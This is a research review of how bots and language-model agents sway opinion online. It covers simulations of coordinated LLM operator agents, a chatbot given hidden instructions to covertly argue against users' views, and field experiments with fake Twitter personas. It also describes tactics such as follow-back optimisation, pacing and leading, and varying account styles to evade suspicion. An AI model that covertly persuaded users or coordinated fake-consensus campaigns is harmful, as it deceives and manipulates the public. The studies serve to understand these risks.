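Bots may influence people they never interact with. In 2022 Niccolò Pescetelli and colleagues published *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, which describes a simulation where a single bot made up 1 percent of the population. A recommender system learned from everyone's behaviour, including the bot's, and chose what each person saw. The bot shifted average opinion even when no person interacted with it.

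Many recommender systems work by finding items that the same people like. If a bot likes both gardening posts and posts against immigration, the system becomes slightly more likely to show the anti-immigration posts to gardeners. They see posts written by real people and never see the bot itself.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) measured how much of ordinary users' recommendations a coordinated group can capture this way. Li and colleagues built small simulated platforms from records of news reading, film ratings and music listening. Each had 200 agents and 1,000 items, 40 of which the coordinated accounts promoted. In each of 30 rounds, the software recommended ten items to every user, recorded the response and updated its rankings. The researchers paired each run with an otherwise identical one without coordinated activity, so they could subtract the places the promoted items would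 have won anyway.

When the software chose items at random, accounts gained essentially nothing by coordinating. When it ranked items by popularity, coordinated accounts gained an extra 47 percent of all the places in ordinary users' lists on the music platform and an extra 14 percent on the film platform. The gains were similar, at 39 percent for music and 16 percent for films, when the ranking was also based on personal interests, freshness and quality.

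A more sophisticated recommender was harder to exploit. In a separate test on film data, Li and colleagues used one that learns from the whole network of links between users and items. Fake profiles had almost no effect until they made up about 20 percent of users, and at 25 percent they gained only about 3.5 percent of the places. The large gains on the simpler platforms were also partly due to the platforms' small size. The coordinated accounts there produced 1,120 interactions, which is a lot among 200 users but would go unnoticed on X. Li and colleagues measured what users were shown, and they note that this doesn't establish that anyone was persuaded.

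### Crowding out better posts

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examines competition for space in the feed. The simulation used 10,006 real Twitter accounts and the links between them, plus about 500 simulated fake accounts. Every post had a quality, such as its accuracy, and a separate appeal. Each user's feed held only the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Half the time, a user wrote a new post. Otherwise they reposted one from the feed, chosen with a probability proportional to its appeal, its freshness and the number of times the accounts they followed had shared it.

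The fake accounts produced only posts of zero quality. Their three tactics were getting real users to follow them (infiltration), making posts irresistibly appealing (deception), and sharing the same post many times so that it looked popular (flooding). Truong and colleagues compared the average quality of posts in real users' feeds with the average in the same network without fake accounts.

| Tactic | Quality of feeds, compared with no fake accounts |
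|---|---|
| Each user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | less than 50% |
| 1% chance, with every fake post at maximum appeal | about 70% |
| 1% chance, with each fake post shared 64 times | less than 70% |
| 10% chance, with maximum appeal and flooding | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage, which fits the importance of the follow-back. But an infiltration rate of 10 percent is very high. With 500 fake accounts, the average user follows about 50 of them, along with about 180 real people, compared with five fake accounts at 1 percent. People on Twitter rarely interacted with bots, so few real operators are likely to have come near 10 percent.

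Platforms often let researchers see only reposts, which left out most of a post's audience in the simulation. Roughly ten times as many people saw a post as reposted it. For posts from fake accounts, ten times as many reposts brought about six times as many viewers, compared with about four times for posts from real users.

### Whether targeting helps

Truong and colleagues also tried aiming the fake accounts at particular kinds of users. Each fake account kept the same number of followers, but those followers were more likely to have large audiences, to share misinformation often, or to be on one side of politics. In all three cases, average quality across the network was higher than when followers were random, so targeting made the fake accounts less harmful.

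Hunter and Zaman found the opposite, that careful targeting greatly increased the effect of their single agent. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Truong and colleagues averaged the quality of everyone's feeds, and a feed of 15 posts can't get worse once all 15 are junk. When the fake accounts all pursue the same popular users, they keep filling the same feeds and leave most others alone. Their posts also compete for the few reposts each popular user will make. Hunter and Zaman instead measured where opinions settle. In their model, a user whom the agent has won over expresses the new opinion in every later post, so persuading a well-placed follower has an effect that lasts and spreads.

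The number of fake accounts also matters. Hunter and Zaman's single agent, which had 100 followers, could not come close to saturating anyone's feed. Using an earlier version of Truong and colleagues' model, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that targeting popular users was slightly more harmful than having random users follow the bots when infiltration was low. Targeting was less harmful only when users had more than about a 1 percent chance of following each bot. An operator with few followers therefore has reason to choose them carefully, while one with thousands may do better to spread them out.

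Popular users aren't always the best targets, even for a single bot. When Keijzer and Mäs linked their bot to a twelfth of the population, it did slightly better with the least connected agents than with the most connected ones. They suggest that small, close-knit groups reinforce a new belief until it is strong enough to spread.

In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the targeted users ended up with worse feeds than they would have had otherwise, and the average improved only because other users were spared. The better average should not reassure the people being targeted, because an operator trying to swing one district or one group of undecided people wouldn't care about it.

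### Language models as operators

In the simulations so far, the bots repeat themselves according to a fixed rule. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) used language models as the bots to see whether they would organise themselves. Fifty agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, shared a platform that resembled X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that no other agent knew. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed.

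Orlando and colleagues ran the campaign in three ways. In one, the operators knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they also met every five rounds to review their results and agree on a plan. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
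| Ordinary users' reposts per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the chain of posts that followed | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Knowing their teammates made the operators about as tightly knit as joint planning did, but it increased reposts by ordinary users only about three fifths as much. Comments hardly changed, and the operators' audience became no more varied. The hashtag figures include the operators' own posts, so they overstate how widely other users adopted the hashtag.

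More than 80 percent of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer operator posts that contained it, while opposed users took longer. Orlando and colleagues caution that using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign, and they did not measure anyone's opinion of the candidate.

The operators could also reach users easily without earning a follow-back, because they were a fifth of all accounts and half of each user's recommendations came at random from accounts the user didn't follow. The word "emergent" in the title needs some qualification. The paper's main text states that the agents had no coordination guidelines, but its appendix describes the teammate version of the prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the operators may have worked together partly because they were instructed to.

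With only ten operators, almost every possible link between them already existed, which could hide an advantage of planning. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and found consistent results.

### Ten thousand simulated civilians

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole campaign, from scouting the population to revising the message, and measured changes in belief as well as activity. Each main run had 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 operators, with the model Gemma 4 31B choosing actions and writing posts. A separate manager program sent the operators private guidance. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The study ran each campaign 13 times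 and paired every run with one that had the same ordinary users but no operators.

Whenever a civilian came across a post, a language model rated how relevant and persuasive it was, which way it pointed, and how confident the rating was. A fixed formula then changed the civilian's belief:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence in the rating

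For example, with persuasiveness and trust at 0.5, confidence at 0.8, the update rate at 0.1 and everything else at 1, one post moves a belief by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Compared with the runs without operators, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, while trust in institutions fell by 0.336. These shifts in average belief were statistically clear but small, at 1.3 to 3.4 percent of the scale, even though operators made up one account in eleven and had interacted with about half of all civilians.

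The designers chose the update rate, and doubling it would roughly double the result. A small result therefore doesn't show that realistic simulations agree with the small effects measured in real people. The formula also ignores how far a civilian's belief already is from the message, so a one-sided campaign that ran long enough could push people to the end of the scale. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

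Civilians talked about public institutions in 43 percent of their measured posts by the end of that campaign, but only 1 percent mentioned eating insects and 3 percent concerned Russia. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects nevertheless rose by the same amount, so the volume of conversation was a poor guide to the change in belief. The institutions campaign left civilians further apart in their beliefs as well as less trusting on average. The measure of how widely their beliefs differed ended at 4.7, against 3.9 in the paired runs without operators.

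### Populations that change without any campaign

Language-model users pose a problem that rule-based users don't, because they bring opinions and habits from their training. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) measured how much this matters by running some simulated populations without trying to influence them.

Nasim and Fay gave 30 agents personas and starting attitudes, and each agent followed four others. In every round, each agent read what those four had written and then rewrote its own short opinion. A different model scored the opinions from −1 (complete rejection of a claim) to 1 (complete acceptance). They ran the simulation for eight claims, with the same spread of starting attitudes each time.

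With no campaign, average opinion fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and rose by 0.15 on the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. Each change was 7.5 percent of the scale, more than twice the largest effect in IO Factory. A researcher who compared opinions only before and after a campaign would wrongly attribute this drift to the campaign. When campaigns for and against the MMR claim ran together, drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change.

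The agents' opinions also converged. On every claim, their variance (a measure of spread) fell by 29 to 45 percent without any campaign. Such convergence can change the result of a vote even when the average opinion stays the same, and this can be mistaken for the effect of a campaign. For example, ten voters could have an average opinion of 0.54, with only four above the 0.5 needed to vote yes. If they all drifted to the average, the yes vote would rise from four to ten.

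Real people don't seem to converge this much. Nasim and Fay cite the DEBATE benchmark, which compares human discussions on more than a hundred topics with discussions among language models playing people. In that comparison, the models agreed too readily. In Nasim and Fay's own pilot, agents that chose their own opening opinions all hedged and scored exactly 0.

IO Factory and CoSimRec both remove the drift from the result by comparing each campaign with an otherwise identical run that has no campaign. Orlando and colleagues had no run without operators, which matters less for a hashtag that only the operators knew at the start. But comparing runs can't correct errors in how simulated users respond to a campaign. If they give in to their neighbours too easily, they may also pass on a bot's message too easily.

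The campaigners can be unrealistic as well. Nasim and Fay used Claude Sonnet 5 to write the campaign messages, and it often argued against its assigned side when that side was false. For example, 97 percent of the messages meant to support the MMR claim argued that it was wrong. The campaign against the claim about child deaths raised acceptance of that claim by 0.21, partly because 58 percent of the campaign's messages supported it. A real operator would switch to a more compliant model, so a simulation like this could badly underestimate what a real campaign would do.

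The choice of simulated user can also change which strategy looks best. Nasim and Fay had two opposing campaigns decide whether to send their messages early, late or throughout. They ran the contest among language-model users, then replayed it among simple bounded-confidence users with the same networks and deliveries. With the simple users, both sides did best by waiting until the end. With the language models, no pair of timing choices was stable, because the side promoting the claim gained by avoiding its opponent's timing and the other side generally gained by matching it.

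### What calibration against real users would require

Researchers would need to start with people whom no campaign is targeting. They could ask real groups to discuss a range of topics, measure how far average opinion drifts and how much disagreement remains, and then adjust the simulated users until they behave similarly. For the spiral of silence, they would also have to record what participants privately think and whether they are willing to say it, since the theory depends on the difference between people's private opinions and the ones they express.

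The simulations would need realistic figures for reach. Truong and colleagues set the chance that a user follows a fake account, and Orlando and colleagues' recommender delivered the operators' posts automatically. Data from a live platform could replace these assumptions with the share of users who follow back an unfamiliar account and the number of its posts they then see.

Measuring people's response is harder. In a randomised experiment, researchers could show people a known number of posts and survey them before, just afterwards and some weeks later. One such experiment couldn't calibrate the formula in IO Factory, because the formula multiplies seven factors, and doubling one while halving another gives the same result. Researchers would have to vary the source, the number of repetitions and the strength of the argument separately to learn how much each matters.

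The scoring needs checking as well. When Nasim and Fay had a second, larger model score a sample of the opinions in their study, its scores agreed closely with the first model's (a correlation of 0.93). But both models came from the same family and could make the same errors, and no one had compared the scores with human judgements. Olejnik and colleagues call for that comparison in their own work, and for tests of whether the results change with a different model or a reworded prompt.

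A simulator adjusted in all these ways should then have to predict the results of an experiment its designers didn't use to adjust it. Gauthier and colleagues' study of X would make a good test because it measured both engagement and political views in the same people. The simulator would need to reproduce the rise in engagement and the shift in policy views without changing party loyalty.

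## Laboratory experiments on group influence and AI persuasion

Laboratory experiments use real people instead of simulated users. Some put bots into small groups, much as the network models do, and others measure how much an AI can change one person's opinion in conversation.

### Six fixed bots in a voting game

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, recruited 2,520 people online to play a voting game. Each game had 24 players in two equal parties, yellow and purple. For four minutes, players could switch their intended vote while watching a poll of a few other players. If a party ended with more than 60 percent of the vote, its members earned four times as much as the losers. If neither party did, nobody earned anything, so a yellow player whose party seemed to be losing had a reason to vote purple and secure the smaller payment.

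The researchers varied who saw whom. One party can have an advantage even when both are the same size and appear in polls equally often. Suppose each of 24 players sees six others and appears in six polls, so that each party fills 72 of the 144 places. If 16 players see four yellows and two purples, and the other eight see one yellow and five purples, two thirds of the players see yellow winning. Purple has wasted much of its influence on eight people who needed less persuading. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to waste one party's votes. When they arranged the links to favour one party, it received 57 percent of the vote on average, and 67 percent in its best game.

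In other games, the researchers gave six of the 24 places to bots that never changed their declared vote and were positioned to help one party. That party averaged 53 percent, a clear but small gain, and did not win significantly more games. The bots had a much larger effect on whether either party won. One party passed 60 percent in 55 percent of the ordinary games, but in only 18 percent of the games with these bots. When the researchers placed bots evenly on both sides, every game ended in deadlock.

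### How large a committed minority has to be

A committed minority is a small group that keeps to one position whatever others do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how large one must be to overturn an established habit. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random, showed both the same face and asked each to type a name for it. Players earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who secretly worked for them and always used a different name.

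In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21 percent of the players, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

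This sharp threshold arises because people learn from recent encounters. A player earns most by using the name that most partners use, and Centola and colleagues could predict 80 percent of choices by assuming that players remembered roughly their last 9 to 13 meetings. Suppose a player remembers 12. The new name will be in the majority among those meetings about once in 1,500 times if 15 percent of partners are confederates, but about once in 70 times if 25 percent are. Each player who switches also makes others more likely to meet the new name, so once there are enough confederates, people switch to it faster than they switch back.

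Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold rises if people have longer memories but stays well below half. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports a similar range from a later simulation, with no change when the minority was below 19 percent and rapid change above 25 percent.

In the naming game, a group's influence depends on its share of each person's encounters. An influence agent's operator could not supply a quarter of all accounts on a large platform, but a few dozen accounts might supply a quarter of the posts in a small forum or under a new hashtag.

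### Slightly random bots that help a group

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested bots that helped people reach a goal they already shared. They placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20. Each player picked one of three colours and could see only the players they were linked to. Each group had five minutes to choose colours so that no two linked players had the same one, and everyone's pay depended on how quickly the group succeeded.

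Groups often got stuck because each player had chosen the best colour given their neighbours' choices, yet a clash remained. Someone then had to make a choice that looked wrong locally so that others could rearrange themselves. In some networks, three bots replaced three people. Bots that sat in the best-connected positions and chose at random 10 percent of the time cut the median time from 232 seconds to 103, and the share of groups that finished in time rose from 67 to 85 percent. Bots that were completely predictable, very random or placed elsewhere made no clear difference.

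Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly helped, which could be luck. But when Shirado and Christakis repeated the test with 340 more people who knew that bots were playing, the times were similar. In a laboratory example of relay, the bots also reduced deadlocks between people who had no link to a bot, because players near the bots changed how they played with everyone else.

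Bots can increase cooperation more by changing who is linked to whom than by setting an example. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people repeatedly decided whether to contribute to a common fund. When bots intervened in players' choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60 to 79 percent. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that a single bot increased cooperation by openly suggesting links between cooperators, while several hidden bots that only cooperated did not. On a social platform, the recommender system mostly determines who meets whom, and an influence agent can affect this only indirectly.

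### Why a paid game differs from politics

Players arrived with no attachment to a colour or to a name for a face, and the researchers paid them to coordinate, whereas nobody pays voters to match their neighbours. A yellow player who votes purple to avoid deadlock has not come to prefer purple. The tactic also works only on players who would rather lose than see nobody win, since, as Stewart and colleagues point out, people who prefer deadlock to defeat ignore the polls entirely. Because the sums were small, players had little to lose by switching, but people can lose friends by changing sides on abortion or immigration.

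Centola and colleagues accept that emotional commitment would add resistance. When they built a bias towards the existing convention into their model, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but they did not test this with people. The games most closely resemble situations where people want to fit in, such as when they decide which slogans to repeat or which views seem acceptable to voice. The experiments therefore support claims about public behaviour, including the silencing effect in Ross and colleagues' simulation, better than claims about private belief.

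### One long conversation with an AI

Experiments on AI persuasion measure people's own views, usually right after a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers raised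 it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who improved to 9.7 points. When they also limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 when unrestricted. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. An influence agent that posts two sentences at a time loses most of this advantage, though it could regain some in a long exchange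 of replies or private messages.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. This is consistent with the network models, where other accounts pull a person's opinion back once the persuader stops posting. In those models, an influence agent prevents this by continuing to post, so its success depends on the effect of repeated,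 small exposures.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated small doses of AI persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

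The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment from the state to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and conversations about work or money can easily lead to it. For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view, briefly and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone else who took the survey had a conversation about something unrelated. About four in five people in each group answered the survey.

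The table shows how far opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, in standard deviations.

| | Shift |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 |
| Estimate for people the covert arguments reached | 0.068 |
| The same estimate, for people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on votes could be zero. The shift of 0.034 on the full opinion scale is barely distinguishable from zero.

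The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to all users' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, and basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

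The covert arguments did not reach everyone, but that explains only part of the gap between their effect and that of the open conversation. Among the people they did reach, the estimated effect was twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert arguments were shorter, and the sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

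Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, while covert mentions might have been weeks old. The estimate was larger for people with a recent opening, which suggests that timing mattered, although those people used the chatbot differently from the rest. Nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a rough guide, if the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months.

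The experiment found no sign that additional persuasive conversations increased the effect, but the test was weak. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third had 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. The comparison is so uncertain that it could have missed a difference as large as the average effect.

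Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it afterwards, but they didn't use it any less during the experiment.

### From a chatbot to a stranger's account

An influence agent can bring up its subject unprompted. If it posts once a day for eight weeks, a follower who sees everything gets 56 posts, whereas Velez and colleagues' covert group averaged two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. But the agent first has to get a follow-back or a recommendation, and people can scroll past a post in under a second, while they usually read an answer they asked for.

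The covert mentions are probably the nearest laboratory equivalent to a post in a feed, since both put a sentence or two in front of someone who was thinking about something else. If posts work about as well, an influence agent's posts should produce shifts closer to 1 point than to 21. The effect could be smaller, because participants had used the chatbot for weeks and may have trusted it more than they would a stranger's account. But participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so the effect could be larger on people who follow an account posing as a neighbour and have no such warning.

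The experiment also provides little evidence about the long-run equilibrium that Hunter and Zaman calculated, because two or three mentions in eight weeks would barely start the process. Velez and colleagues measured each participant separately, so the experiment could not detect whether participants passed arguments on to friends. Participants did not see likes or other accounts that seemed to agree, which a swarm uses to create synthetic consensus.

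### Several AI voices in agreement

Few experiments have shown people several AI accounts that appear to agree with each other, and the closest ones use group chats rather than social media feeds. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 British and American participants discuss one factual claim and one question of values with three AI agents. Each discussion had four rounds. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two supported them. In another version, the two supporters changed sides one after the other in the last two rounds.

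On factual claims, participants who faced three opponents changed their opinions most and fastest. Their opinions moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than those of people in the gradual version. Midway through, they were also more confident than people who faced a single opponent. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent, which suggests that a fake majority may be better at spreading a false claim than at changing what people want from politics.

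Those figures measure the size of the change but not its direction, so they include people who moved away from the agents' position. On a measure that tracked direction, the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original view more firmly. Operators can reduce the risk of this reaction by giving each account its own style, as in an AI swarm.

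Three opponents also write more opposing arguments than one, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's opinions shift further when they hear more claims. Lee and Lee's design therefore can't separate the effect of apparent agreement from the effect of extra argument. In *Multi-Agents Are Social Groups* (2025), which Lee and Lee cite, Tianqi Song and colleagues kept the content of the discussion the same and varied whether it came from one agent or several. People's opinions shifted further towards the agents' position when there were several.

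Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results, according to a summary in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). One team found that people did not conform to a group of robots, another found that they did, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. In another experiment, people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade a second agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. An operator could cheaply stage the same scene by having one fake account slowly persuade another in the replies.

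A closer test of synthetic consensus would use an ordinary-looking feed. All participants would see the same posts, but some would see them under one name and others under ten apparently unrelated names. Researchers would then ask participants what they think and what they believe most other people think.

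## Field experiments with automated accounts on live platforms

Field experiments on live platforms test two assumptions in most models: that strangers will follow an automated account, and that following it changes their behavior.

### Who follows back

Que and colleagues built their follow-back model on data from six Twitter accounts belonging to Moroccan artists who wanted to promote their work. The accounts approached people who had recently tweeted about Morocco or art, and the researchers checked a week later who had responded. They recorded more than 6,000 interactions.

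In the first test, five of the accounts each tried a different approach on 150 to 220 people, while the sixth posted its art, contacted nobody and gained no followers. Retweeting someone's post led them to follow the account about 5 percent of the time, and following them did so about 14 percent of the time. Doing both worked nearly 30 percent of the time, more than the two rates combined. Because each approach had its own account, some of the difference could be due to the accounts themselves.

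The researchers then bought followers for the artists, up to 10,000 for one account, and found no clear effect on follow-backs. The target's own account mattered much more, and people who followed many accounts and had few followers were the most likely to follow back.

Mutual contacts also helped. In the last test, each additional person whom the target followed and who already followed the agent raised the odds of a follow-back by about a third. (The agents didn't create these mutual contacts at random, so part of the effect may come from shared interests.) The resulting model is

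chance of a follow-back = s × (1 + β × number of mutual contacts)

where s is the target's chance of following back with no mutual contacts, and β measures how much each one helps. Suppose that s is 20 percent for everyone, β is 0.28, and the agent wants to reach Ana. If it first approaches one account she follows, it expects to gain 0.2 mutual contacts, and her chance rises only to 21 percent. If it first approaches 20 of the accounts she follows, it expects to gain four, and her chance rises to about 42 percent.

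The agent should therefore approach people only after it has approached the accounts they follow. This order is impossible in some parts of real networks because they contain loops, such as two people who follow each other, so Que and colleagues used an optimisation program to decide which links to exploit. In simulations on real Twitter networks, their method won up to about ten times as many follow-backs as simple methods.

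Politics also affects whether users follow a bot. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* describes a field experiment with six Democratic and six Republican bots that differed only in their names and politics. Users were significantly more likely to follow back a bot from their own party. For *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released bots that had no politics of their own but began by following different news sources. Bots with partisan connections, especially conservative ones, tended to gain more followers. An agent that wants to change people's minds therefore has a reason to pose as someone who already agrees with them.

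Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, ran an experiment covering 28,582 X users who followed sources of health misinformation. Advertisements asked users to follow a health institution or a health influencer instead. The version that appealed to people's independence and recommended a well-known institution drew significantly more clicks than the others, but the campaign did not change whom people followed.

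### An empty profile that became famous

One of the earliest experiments began by accident on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes a data-collection program that visited users' profiles about twice a month from a blank account. In July 2010 the site began showing users who had visited their profiles, and people noticed the account and wrote to it. By the end, it had 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people. Only a well-known writer had received messages from more people.

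The researchers then tested whether the account could influence anyone. In November 2011 it sent about 3,000 messages to Italian users, each suggesting one person to add as a contact. Over the next 36 hours, 361 of the recipients added somebody, and 52 percent of them added the person the account had suggested.

That figure leaves out everyone who added nobody. About 188 people, or roughly 6 percent of those who received a suggestion, took it. More might have done so if the site's administrators had not soon suspended the account and deleted its messages. Many of the suggestions also came from software that predicted whom users were likely to add anyway. But about 11 percent of the successful suggestions were for people the researchers had picked at random, whom users were very unlikely to have found on their own within a day and a half.

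Adding a contact on a book site takes almost no effort, and the experiment did not involve anyone's political views. The more lasting result was a quarrel among users about the bot. A group of 102 users formed to defend it and a group of 72 formed to oppose it, largely along existing divisions in the network.

### Agreeing first and arguing later

*Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (Yang, Qureshi and Zaman, 2020) describes the experiment closest to a real influence agent, which ran on Twitter from September 2018 to March 2019. The researchers looked for users who had posted hashtags such as #CloseThePorts and #RefugeesNotWelcome, and tried to make them more favourable to immigration. They created three accounts that posed as white men in London and posted about football and other everyday subjects for a while to look human. Each account followed the users assigned to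 it and liked one of their tweets.

The accounts approached 6,913 users, and 1,478 followed back. By the end, some of these users had gone private, deleted their accounts or been suspended, leaving 1,336 still available. Yang and colleagues base their reported follow-back rate of 19.3 percent on those 1,336.

Each account then treated its followers differently for three months:

- The control account posted nothing.
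- The arguing account posted one pro-immigration tweet a day.
- The "pacing and leading" account posted one tweet a day, beginning with a month of anti-immigration messages. In the second month it expressed doubts, and in the third it was openly pro-immigration.

The two active accounts also liked tweets by a randomly chosen half of their followers, at most one a day. In the final month, the researchers kept all the accounts silent to look for lasting effects.

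Yang and colleagues measured how often followers used the word "illegals", a derogatory term for immigrants. Their published counts give these rates per 10,000 tweets:

| | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Silent month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 28 | 21 | 34 | 15 |
| Arguing | 15 | 23 | 25 | 42 | 26 |
| Arguing plus likes | 20 | 37 | 39 | 59 | 33 |
| Pacing and leading | 18 | 31 | 29 | 56 | 30 |
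| Pacing and leading plus likes | 16 | 28 | 16 | 41 | 27 |

Arguing combined with likes did worst in all three active months. In the second and third months, followers used the word significantly more than the control group did, which the researchers call a backfire effect. They suggest that the likes drew attention to tweets these followers disliked. Pacing and leading combined with likes did best in the second month, when the account was voicing doubts.

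Even then, it did not clearly reduce use of the word compared with the control group. Its followers used the word 75 times that month, compared with about 99 expected at the control group's rate, and the difference was not significant at the 1 percent level the researchers chose. After the accounts stopped posting, all four treated groups used the word about twice as often as the control group, which Yang and colleagues could not explain.

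The result partly fits the bounded-confidence models, in which a bot can win over users whose opinions are far from its goal by starting close to their views. But in those models a message too far from someone's opinion has no effect, whereas in this experiment it seemed to push people the other way.

### How far to trust the Twitter result

The experiment used only one account for each kind of message, so it can't separate the effect of the strategy from that of a particular persona or a few badly worded tweets. The test of likes is more reliable because Yang and colleagues assigned them at random among followers of the same account. But the group that would receive arguments plus likes was already using the word about a third more often than the group that would receive only arguments. By the third month, use had risen to 2.9 times its starting rate in the group with likes and 2.8 times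 in the group without. Much of the apparent harm from likes that month therefore reflects a difference that existed before the experiment began.

The control group is also a weak baseline. Its 107 members used the word only 34 times in the silent month, so a few prolific users could have changed the result. Yang and colleagues assigned users to accounts at random, but users decided whether to follow. Of the people each account approached, 15 percent followed the control account and 23 percent followed the arguing account, so the two groups of followers may have differed from the start.

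A single word is also a narrow measure of opinion. People can oppose immigration without writing "illegals", and they can stop using the word without changing their minds. News affected how often people used it, too. In the third month, part of the American government shut down in a dispute over border wall funding, and use of the word rose in every group. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected every group equally, but a group with more Americans would have reacted more strongly.

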